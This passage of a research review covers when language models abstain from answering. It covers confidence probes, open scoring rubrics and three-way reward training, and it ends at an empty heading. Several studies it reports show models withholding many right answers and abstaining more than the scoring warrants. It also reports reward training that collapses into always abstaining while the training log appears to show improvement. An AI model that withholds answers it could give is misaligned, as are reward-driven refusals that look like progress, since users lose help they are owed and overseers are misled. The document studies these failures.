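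A "false" abstention can still be a reasonable decision, because the label depends on whether the right answer was on the list, not on whether the model could identify it. The paper's other figures imply that when the right answer was available, ChatGPT Astra chose it about 34 per cent of the time and a wrong one about 3 per cent of the time. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol was right about 58 per cent of the time and wrong about 42 per cent. If each right answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, Astra scores about 31 per 100 questions and Sol about 16, even though Astra had by far the most false abstentions.

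Astra's false commitments are harder to excuse. It rarely chose a wrong option when the right one was listed, but did so on a quarter of the questions when the right one was missing, so it seems to have judged the options partly by comparing them with one another. The wording may have contributed too. If a model can produce the right answer but the list omits it, the accurate response is "none of these", which denies all the options. The only alternative to choosing an option was "I abstain from answering", which suggests having no view. Some of the options marked wrong may also have been defensible, because language models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

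### Confidence and answerability

A model can go wrong by answering a question it should have declined because it didn't know the answer, or because the question had no answer to know. If low confidence reliably revealed both problems, developers could handle them with one threshold. Benedikt Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on five small open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. (He is not the Wagner who wrote *Committing to Indecision*.)

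The questions came from SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Wagner sorted them into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those with no determinate answer. He then compared two signals. One was the model's confidence in its reply, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote. The other came from a probe, a simple statistical classifier that he trained on the numbers inside the model after it had processed each question, to predict whether the question was answerable. The table gives the average signals for the smallest model, in standard deviations from the mean.

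| Signal | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the reply | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability, from the probe | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Confidence was high for right answers and about equally low for wrong answers and unanswerable questions, so it couldn't distinguish between the last two. The probe grouped right and wrong answers together and set the unanswerable questions apart. To test whether this was only because right and wrong answers had the same label in training, Wagner retrained the probe without the wrongly answered questions. It still placed them close to the correctly answered ones.

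He used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well each signal separated two groups. AUROC is the chance that a random member of one group gets a higher value than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across the five models, confidence scored 0.64 to 0.84 at separating right answers from wrong ones, but only 0.54 to 0.67 at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The probe scored 0.97 to 0.99 on answerability.

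The probe's figures are less impressive than they look. The unanswerable questions in SelfAware are often about philosophy and use different words from the answerable ones. A program using only which words a question contained scored 0.87. Asking the smallest model whether it could answer the question scored 0.88, though this worked much less well for some of the other models.

Wagner's second test is better evidence, because all its questions came from one Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the questions in his sample rested on a false assumption. The word-counting program scored only 0.59. The models' confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so it was about the same for replies to mistaken questions as for replies to sound ones. A probe trained on these questions scored 0.69 to 0.73, which is useful but far below 0.99.

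This explains the Neosporin reply. Without special instructions, Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of the false assumptions. When Wagner told it to point out any that it found, it challenged 74 per cent of them, but also 57 per cent of the sound questions. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76 per cent of the false assumptions and 78 per cent of the sound questions. The instruction made the models object more often but no better at telling when to object. When Wagner gave Llama the instruction only for questions that the probe rated as doubtful, it challenged 42 per cent of the false assumptions and 14 per cent of the sound questions. An evaluation that measured only how often a model caught false assumptions would have favoured giving the instruction for every question.

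These results support at least two dimensions, because a model can be good at flagging its own doubtful answers and poor at flagging defective questions. But they come from small models, and frontier models may be better at both. The Arctic test doesn't resolve this, because all its questions have an answer and only the list of options is defective.

Wagner set one limit on how many unanswerable questions a system could answer and another on how many wrong answers it could let through. He then counted how many of Llama's 16 right answers various rules would keep within both limits. A rule based on confidence alone kept 5. Separate thresholds for confidence and answerability kept 12, and a formula that merged the two signals into one number kept 13. With only 16 right answers, the difference between 12 and 13 isn't meaningful, but the merged number did no worse. A system therefore needs both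 kinds of information to decide whether to answer, though it can base the decision on a single number. The merged number doesn't show whether the remaining errors come from gaps in knowledge or from bad questions, and a single benchmark score has the same limitation.

Refusals add another dimension, because they depend on a rule rather than on either signal. Hedges differ from plain answers in degree, which a stated probability can express. "Abstention" in the broad sense of Wen and colleagues therefore covers several dimensions, and an evaluator who reports it as a single rate is adding up different things. In the narrow sense of "I don't know", abstention is one kind of reply with at least two possible grounds. An evaluator can count such replies on one dimension, but to judge whether they were warranted she also has to know whether the question had an answer and whether the model was likely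 to get it right.

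## Experiments that tell the model how abstention is scored

A student who doesn't know whether an exam deducts marks for errors can't judge whether to guess. Evaluators usually test language models under the same condition, applying a scoring rule that the model isn't shown. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule alongside the question, which they call an open rubric. A rubric is closed if the rule isn't shown.

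For a threshold of 75 per cent, the prompt adds "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" after the question and then states that an abstention earns 75 per cent of the credit for a right answer. When errors carry no penalty, the prompt instructs the model never to abstain and to make its best guess.

### A check that lowers accuracy only when the rule is hidden

Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics, which tell the model the scoring rule, on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used the same 4,326 SimpleQA questions as in their closed-rubric test and the same consistency check, in which the system abstained if a model's two answers disagreed. They ran the test with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for an error. Abstaining can't help when the penalty is 0, so in that case the check picked the better of the two answers instead.

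The table gives each model's score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated (L = 0) | Score, rule stated (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

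The check lowered every model's accuracy when the rule was unstated, but raised every score, including accuracy, when the rule was stated. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the version that lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy to 0.61 abstained when the answers disagreed, while the version that raised it to 0.73 always gave one of them. Still, an open rubric lets a system that can read it switch between these policies, abstaining when errors carry a heavy penalty and guessing when they carry none, so its developer doesn't have to choose one policy for every test.

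Stating the rule helped even without the check. When an error cost a point, Grok 4 scored 0.02 if the rule was hidden and 0.22 if it was stated. The other three models gained between 0.03 and 0.13.

The models also abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one, but still not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so always abstaining would have scored higher. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers a model gave were right, although its instructions were to abstain when it was less than 75 per cent confident.

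An open rubric also lets evaluators check whether a model had been withholding good answers. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2 per cent of the questions and got 16.0 per cent right. When told never to abstain, it abstained on 1.5 per cent and got 21.8 per cent right. For every 100 questions, it answered about 62 more but got only about six more right. If its other answers stayed the same, roughly 9 per cent of the answers it had been withholding were right, compared with 43 per cent of those it gave when no rule was stated. Most of its abstentions were therefore sensible. The instruction also raised its accuracy above that of o4-mini, which rarely abstains and got 20.2 per cent right under the same rule.

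Claude Opus 4.5 had withheld rather more answers, abstaining on 33 per cent of the questions when the scoring rule was unstated. Its accuracy rose by nine points when it was told to guess, which suggests that about a quarter of the withheld answers were right. GPT-5's lead over Claude shrank from 12 points to four, because much of it had come from GPT-5's greater readiness to guess.

### Abstaining more without following the threshold

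A rise in abstention after an evaluator states a threshold does not by itself show that the model is following the threshold. Moon argues that to follow it, the model must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. A prompt that merely reminds the model that it may abstain supplies only the first of these, yet it can raise abstention a great deal.

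Moon tested this on four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) in total. On 500 short factual questions, Moon compared Kalai and colleagues' rule alone with the same rule plus the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rates.

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
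|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. But with the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise abstention.

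The line both names a way to abstain and restricts the form of the reply. Moon tried to separate the two with other wordings. Asking the models to keep the reply to a few words lowered abstention to 9 per cent, so brevity doesn't explain the increase. Telling them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, without stating a threshold, produced 55 per cent abstention. The wordings that stated a 75 per cent threshold without the added line produced between 9 and 35 per cent.

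Averages can hide inconsistent decisions, so Moon also followed each question across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. A model that declines to name a river's source when it needs to be 75 per cent sure should also decline when it needs to be 90 per cent sure, provided its confidence hasn't changed. Without the added line, the checkpoints broke this pattern on 13.5 per cent of questions on average, and one broke it on 40.1 per cent. Random variation could account for some of these reversals, and stating a higher threshold might change a model's confidence. A program that always abstains would pass this check, so passing it is only weak evidence that a model decides well when to answer.

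With the added line, reversals fell sharply, to between 0.2 and 7.6 per cent of questions. The models' steady abstention could then be a consistent policy if they rated nearly all of their answers as less than 50 per cent likely to be right. The final version of OLMo 3 would have to rate its answers that low on 483 of the 500 questions. Its best guesses on those questions were right 32 per cent of the time, so abstaining was often reasonable, but it withheld about 155 right answers.

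Moon also tested applying the threshold outside the model, which scored better at a threshold of 0.5. The procedure asked each model in a fresh chat whether its own answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and compared that probability with the threshold. It answered 46 per cent of the questions and got 71 per cent of those answers right. With the added line, the models on their own answered 7 per cent and got 82 per cent of those right. Their higher accuracy didn't make up for answering so few questions. The average gain over always abstaining was 0.025 for the models and 0.092 for the external threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, there was no clear difference.

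How well the external threshold works depends on how well the conversion fits the questions. Moon fitted the conversion on one question set, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, the method did worse than always abstaining. A developer who uses this method would have to check it again for each new kind of question.

Moon told the models the probability that their answers were correct, to test whether they had failed only because they couldn't estimate it themselves. Each prompt showed a question, the model's own answer and this probability, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Some checkpoints gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, which may have lowered the average. But missing self-knowledge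 is unlikely to explain most of the failure, because the prompt supplied the probability.

### Does confidence drive abstention?

Experiments on larger models had more favourable results. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice with four options.

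They first made the models answer every question. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option, corrected using another 1,000 questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second, and the effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or topic. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 per cent.

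GPT-4o nevertheless chose its abstentions rather badly. It got 63.7 per cent of the questions right when it had to answer, and 69.1 per cent of those it attempted when it could abstain, although it abstained on more than half. Assuming its answers would have stayed the same, about 60 per cent of those it withheld were right. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its abstentions did, so withholding the least confident answers would probably have removed far more errors. The prompt may partly explain this, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. Confidence was the best predictor of abstention that Kumaran and colleagues found, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

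To test for cause and effect, they altered Gemma's internal activity while it answered 500 questions. They averaged the activity for 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, subtracted the average for 25 questions on which the preference was weak, and added the difference to Gemma's activity at varying strengths. Gemma abstained on about 28 per cent of the questions without intervention, 66.5 per cent when pushed towards low confidence, and 7.0 per cent when pushed towards high confidence.

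This shows that the pattern they isolated controls abstention. It is less clear that the pattern is confidence in the answer, because the researchers chose the questions partly by how probable abstaining was. Adding a general readiness to answer could have had the same effect. In a follow-up analysis, they attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the answers, but they measure that shift partly by the probability of abstaining, so the analysis doesn't rule out a general readiness to answer.

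The last experiment is the most like an open rubric. The prompt told each model to rate its confidence silently and, if the rating fell below a threshold, to choose option 5, which meant asking an all-knowing adviser. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its decisions depended about equally on the threshold and its earlier confidence.

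It responded to the threshold without following it exactly. For a model that obeys the instruction, the threshold at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain is the same as its confidence. For GPT-4o, the fitted value, in percentage points, was roughly

1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

At 80 per cent confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46 per cent at which GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer. Moon notes that it abstained on 47 per cent of questions at a threshold of 10 per cent. A well-calibrated model should never abstain at that threshold, because the best of four options always has at least a 25 per cent chance of being correct. DeepSeek came much closer to the ideal, with a multiplier of 1.05 and a shift of −8.5 points.

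### Larger penalties and larger rewards

When a prompt states only the points, the model has to work out the confidence threshold for answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested this with an experiment called RiskEval. The researchers told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost from 0.1 to 100 points. Across that range the correct threshold rises from 9 to 99 per cent, but the models' abstention rates hardly changed.

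Overconfidence explains part of this. A model that puts its chance of being right at 95 per cent should answer when the penalty is 10. But the models' decisions were often inconsistent with their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was about 51 per cent. At penalties of 10 or more, its choice to answer or abstain was consistent with its stated confidence on only 19 per cent of the questions. Instructing the model to use its confidence when deciding whether to abstain made a negligible difference.

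When the researchers applied the correct threshold to the stated confidence afterwards, all ten models scored higher. GPT-5-nano rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale that divides each score by one plus the penalty. But no model reached 0 on that exam at the high penalties, so always abstaining would still have scored higher. Applying a threshold can make a model act on its confidence, but it can't correct confidence that is too high.

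A reward for abstaining seems to influence models more than a penalty for errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. Whenever it abstained, they asked for its best guess to see whether it had withheld an error or a right answer. With these points, it withheld 48 per cent of its errors. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 barely changed this figure, to 47 per cent, while raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased it to 78 per cent.

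Neither response maximises the expected score. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99 per cent confident, so GPT-5 mini should have abstained much more than it did. With a reward of 40, abstaining earns 40 times as much as a right answer, so a model maximising its score would never answer. GPT-5 mini still gave 68 per cent of the right answers it had.

### Why the results conflict

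| Study | Models | What the prompt stated | Abstention as the stakes rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Four frontier models | The threshold | Rose in all cases but one |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Four larger models | The threshold, with a numbered option for abstaining | Rose |
| Moon | 12 small checkpoints | The threshold, with or without a named reply for abstaining | Flat, or fell slightly |
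| *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* | Ten models of various sizes | The points only | Nearly flat |
| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | The points only | Flat for penalties, rose for rewards |

Kalai and colleagues used the same rule as Moon, so the gap between their results might come from model size, the obvious explanation, or from reasoning. The frontier models reason at length before answering, and Moon's 12 checkpoints mostly don't. The choice of questions probably isn't responsible. Moon also ran the four finished small models on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the questions Kalai and colleagues used, and none abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, though with only 200 questions the comparison could have missed a small effect.

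Size can't be the whole explanation, though. The version of DeepSeek V3 that Kumaran and colleagues tested followed a stated threshold fairly closely, while the later version in RiskEval hardly reacted to penalties. Moon also tested two models with 32 billion parameters, and their abstention rates hardly rose as the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9. When the prompt supplied the probability of being right, however, the larger version responded more to the threshold in three families of models.

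The evidence that wording matters is better, because researchers changed the wording while keeping the model and the questions the same. With Kumaran and colleagues' first prompt, Gemma abstained on no more than 34 per cent of questions, even at the highest thresholds. They then had another model paraphrase the prompt 20 times and kept a version with which Gemma abstained on every question at a threshold of 100 per cent. Their Gemma result therefore shows what the model can do with a favourable prompt, and it may behave very differently with an ordinary one.

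The prompt's wording may also explain why abstention stayed low in RiskEval even though "ABSTAIN" was listed as a possible reply. Right after the scoring rule, the model was told to give its best answer and state its confidence, which it could easily take as an instruction to answer rather than abstain. By contrast, Moon's added line presented answering and abstaining as equal alternatives.

How well a model follows the threshold also depends on the task. When Moon described a quiz question and a candidate answer without showing either, Tulu 3 scored 0.30 to 0.51 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 when it could see its own answer. Moon also cites work by Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) found that models made better choices when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. The models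 seem able to do parts of the task separately but not to combine them.

Moon's results still conflict with those of Zong and colleagues. In Kalai and colleagues' rule, the threshold is also the credit for abstaining, so Moon's models should have reacted to it if rewards matter as much as Zong and colleagues found. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstaining at all matters more than the size of the reward. This fits most of the results, but GPT-5 mini did react when the reward grew a hundredfold. Testing several frontier models with both wordings on the same questions would help settle the disagreement.

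### Users who state no threshold

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be, so an open rubric doesn't reproduce ordinary use. When the rubric set zero penalty for errors and told the models to guess, GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 76.7 per cent of the questions and o4-mini to 79.3 per cent. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini was wrong on 20.8 per cent and o4-mini on 76.8 per cent. Someone who types in a question without a rubric would therefore get far fewer false answers from GPT-5-mini than from o4-mini, but a leaderboard that published only the zero-penalty score would not show this difference.

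The best defence of open rubrics is that a model that normally abstains when unsure needn't lose marks for accuracy, because it can guess when the test instructions call for it. But open rubrics don't reward this good default either, so evaluators still need closed-rubric tests that label abstentions separately.

Some people who deploy chatbots could state a threshold even if users don't. A hospital, for example, could put one in its chatbot's standing instructions. Moon's results suggest that the hospital shouldn't assume a small model will obey, and should test the exact wording it plans to use. When no one states a threshold, the chatbot has to judge the stakes from the question, and they are higher for a drug dose than for a film. Kalai and colleagues note that a closed rubric could test this ability if its penalties varied with the harm, but that comparing harms is difficult.

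### Testing which answers a model withholds

Zong and colleagues follow up by asking the model for its best guess, which lets evaluators distinguish good judgment from reluctance to answer. They add the share of wrong answers that the model withheld to the share of right answers that it gave, then subtract 1. A model that withholds every wrong answer and no right ones scores 1, while a model that abstains at random scores 0 on average, however often it abstains.

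The table gives results on PopQA for three prompts. The first only asks for an answer. The second tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain. The third, I-CALM, asks for a confidence figure, states how answers are scored, and adds five principles about honesty and care with evidence.

| Model and prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, among those answered | Errors withheld | Right answers given | Judgment score |
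|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% | 0.044 |
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.345 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.444 |
| Llama 3 8B, "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% | 0.490 |

Llama with the "I don't know" prompt has the highest abstention rate in the table and the lowest error rate among its answers. It achieved the low error rate by declining almost every question, including 99.4 per cent of those it could have got right. With the I-CALM prompt it abstained about half as often, and its abstentions were far better targeted at questions it would have got wrong.

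Users can't rely on the judgment score to choose a prompt, because it ignores how bad errors are. Under I-CALM's points for GPT-5 mini, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70 per cent, but only 64.5 per cent of the model's answers were right. It averaged about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by always abstaining. With the plain "I don't know" prompt, which had a lower judgment score, it would have averaged about 0.45.

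## Experiments that train models on a three-way score

Developers can also train a model on a scoring rule, which changes the model's behavior instead of only measuring it. If scoring by accuracy encourages guessing, training on a score that separates abstentions from errors should make a model guess less.

### One question, four replies

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same question and a grader gives each one a number, called the reward. The training program then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

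Suppose a model writes four replies about who painted a picture. One is right, two are wrong and one is "I don't know". A binary reward gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.25. A three-way reward gives 1 for right, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong, so the average is −0.25. The table shows how far each reply's reward is above or below the average.

| Reply | Binary reward | Three-way reward |
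|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| "I don't know" | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Each wrong answer | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The binary reward discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer, while the three-way reward encourages it. If two of the four replies had been right and one wrong, the three-way average would have been +0.25, above the 0 for abstaining. With a penalty of 1, training therefore encourages abstaining on questions the model gets wrong more often than right. This is the threshold rule at 50 per cent, applied without anyone deciding in advance which questions the model should decline.

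### Fewer errors and fewer answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards by training small open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. (This is Zhepei Wei, not the Jason Wei who led the work on SimpleQA.) The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions when the model could consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
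|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Training with the binary reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. For every 100 questions, the model trained with the three-way reward gave about four fewer right answers than the binary-reward model and 20 fewer wrong ones.

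Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, which produced abstention rates of 15 and 34 per cent. They recommend 0 because it gave the best result for correct answers minus wrong answers, but that measure counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 scores 51.6 and the model trained with 0 scores 49.2. The best reward for abstaining in training, like the best score for it in an evaluation, depends on how much an abstention is worth to users.

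In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty for errors rather than the value of abstaining. They trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model for each penalty, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. About 15 per cent of the answers were wrong with no penalty, compared with fewer than 2 per cent with penalties of 1, 2 or 5. The models trained with these penalties abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

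On competition mathematics, a penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers, from 11.4 to 6.25 per cent of problems, with only about one fewer right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty to 10 reduced the wrong answers to 2.75 per cent, but with another 25 fewer right answers per 100 problems. That increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

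The models could still produce some of the lost answers. When Mohamadi and colleagues let the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 try again each time it abstained, up to 64 attempts in all, its abstentions fell from 19.5 to 0.5 per cent and its right answers rose from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent. About four fifths of the abstentions that disappeared became right answers, so at a penalty of 1, giving those answers scored much better than abstaining.

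An older method, R-Tuning, can lose much more accuracy. Wei and colleagues tested a version in which they sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the target with "I don't know" if none was right, and trained the model to imitate the targets. They then gave it school mathematics problems, which had not been part of the training. The model had solved 83.0 per cent of these before training. Afterwards it solved 2.4 per cent and abstained on 91.3 per cent. The model trained on the three-way reward solved 84.6 per cent.

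### Collapse into always abstaining

Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model ended up abstaining on everything when trained with a penalty of 20. It could have scored higher by answering some puzzles. The model they trained with a penalty of 10 averages 0.56 points per puzzle when each error loses 20 points, whereas always abstaining earns 0. The penalty-10 model also came close to always abstaining. Early in training it abstained on 97 per cent of the easy puzzles, though that share later fell to about 10 per cent.

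*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. In one simulated case, a model has a 90 per cent chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20 per cent chance on the rest, and each error loses 4.5 points. Answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question, always abstaining earns 0, and answering only the easy half gains about 0.2. The last policy is best, but the model has to learn to tell the two halves apart. It can stop losing points sooner by abstaining more on every question, and because the same parameters govern all its decisions, the heavy losses on hard questions also make it abstain on easy ones.

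Once the model almost never answers, there are almost no right answers to reward, so it has little chance to recover. Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull fades along with the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training log appears to show the model improving as it collapses.

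They reproduced the collapse in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had to begin each reply with a marker showing whether it was answering or refusing. On 500 questions it could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control run where they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, which is good evidence that those questions caused the collapse. A model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as quickly and started answering again only after more than 6,000 steps.

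A model can collapse only if answering every question would lose points on average. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL did not meet this condition, and the table above fits their explanation, since the untrained model was right slightly more often than wrong. But without retrieved documents, the untrained Qwen2.5 7B was wrong much more often than right on the same test, and after three-way training it still answered a third of the questions. So meeting the condition does not seem to make collapse inevitable.

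Their remedy is to have the model answer every question during training and estimate its chance of being right, and to apply the threshold only when people use the model. The reward combines a point score for right answers with the Brier score for the estimate. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 98 per cent of the questions and got 94 per cent right.

The remedy doesn't work without the points for right answers. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics with a Brier reward abstained on about 99 per cent of problems, up from 3 per cent before training. This is probably due to the loophole mentioned earlier, that useless replies with zero confidence get a perfect Brier score.

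### One model for several penalties

Training a separate model for each penalty is expensive, so researchers have tried stating the penalty or threshold in the prompt and varying it during training. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, the trained model's abstention rate hardly depended on the stated threshold. The abstention rate of Mohamadi and colleagues' single mathematics model depended more on the stated penalty, but it varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 across separately trained models.

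He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the first failure to the way many training programs scale rewards. After subtracting the average reward, these programs divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose two replies are wrong and two abstain. With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answers end up at −1 and the abstentions at +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are the same. The size of the penalty affects the result only when a group contains correct, wrong and abstaining replies, which was rare in their runs.

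They removed the division and scaled the rewards so that the largest penalties would not dominate. As the target in the prompt rose from 10 to 90 per cent, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. One model can therefore learn to respond to a stated target, although this one fell short of the 90 per cent target.

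Removing the division isn't always enough. Terven and colleagues also removed it when they trained Qwen3-14B, but raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions the model answered by only 2.0 percentage points. In a control run whose reward ignored the threshold, the share fell by 2.2 points. The amount of training may explain the difference from He and colleagues' result, since Terven and colleagues used 504 training questions, while He and colleagues used 30,000 and went through them five times.

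Moon trained with example replies instead of rewards. For each of 2,276 trivia questions, Moon estimated the probability that OLMo 3 7B's answer was right. When the prompt stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, the example reply gave the model's answer if the estimate exceeded the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. The table shows how many test questions the trained model answered.

| Stated threshold | In training? | Questions answered |
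|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 17% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 31% |
| 0.6 | No | 4% |
| 0.75 | No | 1% |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0% |

The model answered about half as many questions at a threshold of 0.3 as at 0.5, whereas a model that followed the threshold would have answered more. It also withheld 94 to 95 per cent of the right answers whose estimated probability was above 0.75. The examples may partly explain this, since only 3.3 per cent of those with a threshold of 0.9 contained an answer.

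A version trained on four thresholds more consistently answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, going from 64 per cent at 0.3 to 27 per cent at 0.5 and 5 per cent at 0.75, but at 0.75 it still did no better than always abstaining. Both versions were also easily disrupted. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the share of questions the first version answered at 0.75 rose from 1 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5 7B, which at 0.75 scored higher than it would have by always abstaining.

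### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer can also leave the decision to abstain out of the model's training. Terven and colleagues compared three ways to make Qwen3-14B abstain. The first was reinforcement learning with a three-way reward. The second was a filter that, like Moon's external threshold, withholds answers the original model rates as too unlikely to be right. The third was a selector, a copy of the model that they trained on 8,000 answers to recognise correct ones.

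The table gives averages for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. A right answer scores 1 minus the threshold, a wrong answer scores minus the threshold, and an abstention scores 0.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong, among those answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (best of four versions) | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
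| Filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |

The selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the filter and made fewer errors, but on NQ-Open, which it wasn't trained on, it scored lower than always abstaining would have. The reinforcement learning results varied too much between runs to show which version was best. In an earlier round, the three-way reward had clearly beaten a binary one for all three models tested, on both sets of questions, but these experiments don't show that it beats a good filter.

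To find the source of TruthRL's advantage, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared it with the untrained model plus a filter that withheld low-confidence answers. The filter was set so that both systems answered the same share of questions. With a strong measure of confidence, about 85 per cent of the answers the filter withheld were wrong. The untrained model had wrongly answered about 84 per cent of the questions TruthRL declined. TruthRL was therefore no better than the filter at choosing when to abstain, and its lower error rate came from giving better answers.

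They then trained models on a binary reward and filtered the answers afterwards. At matched coverage, this method's error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's. The gain came from one reasoning model, and TruthRL did slightly better on the other two. The filter's practical advantage is that a developer can change its threshold at any time. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, its coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings, a much weaker effect than Wei and colleagues had found on CRAG.

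Mohamadi and colleagues, however, found that models trained with high penalties outscored a model whose answers were filtered by a threshold on its stated confidence. Even so, a system trained with a binary reward need not guess if something else decides which answers to release.

### Coarser answers

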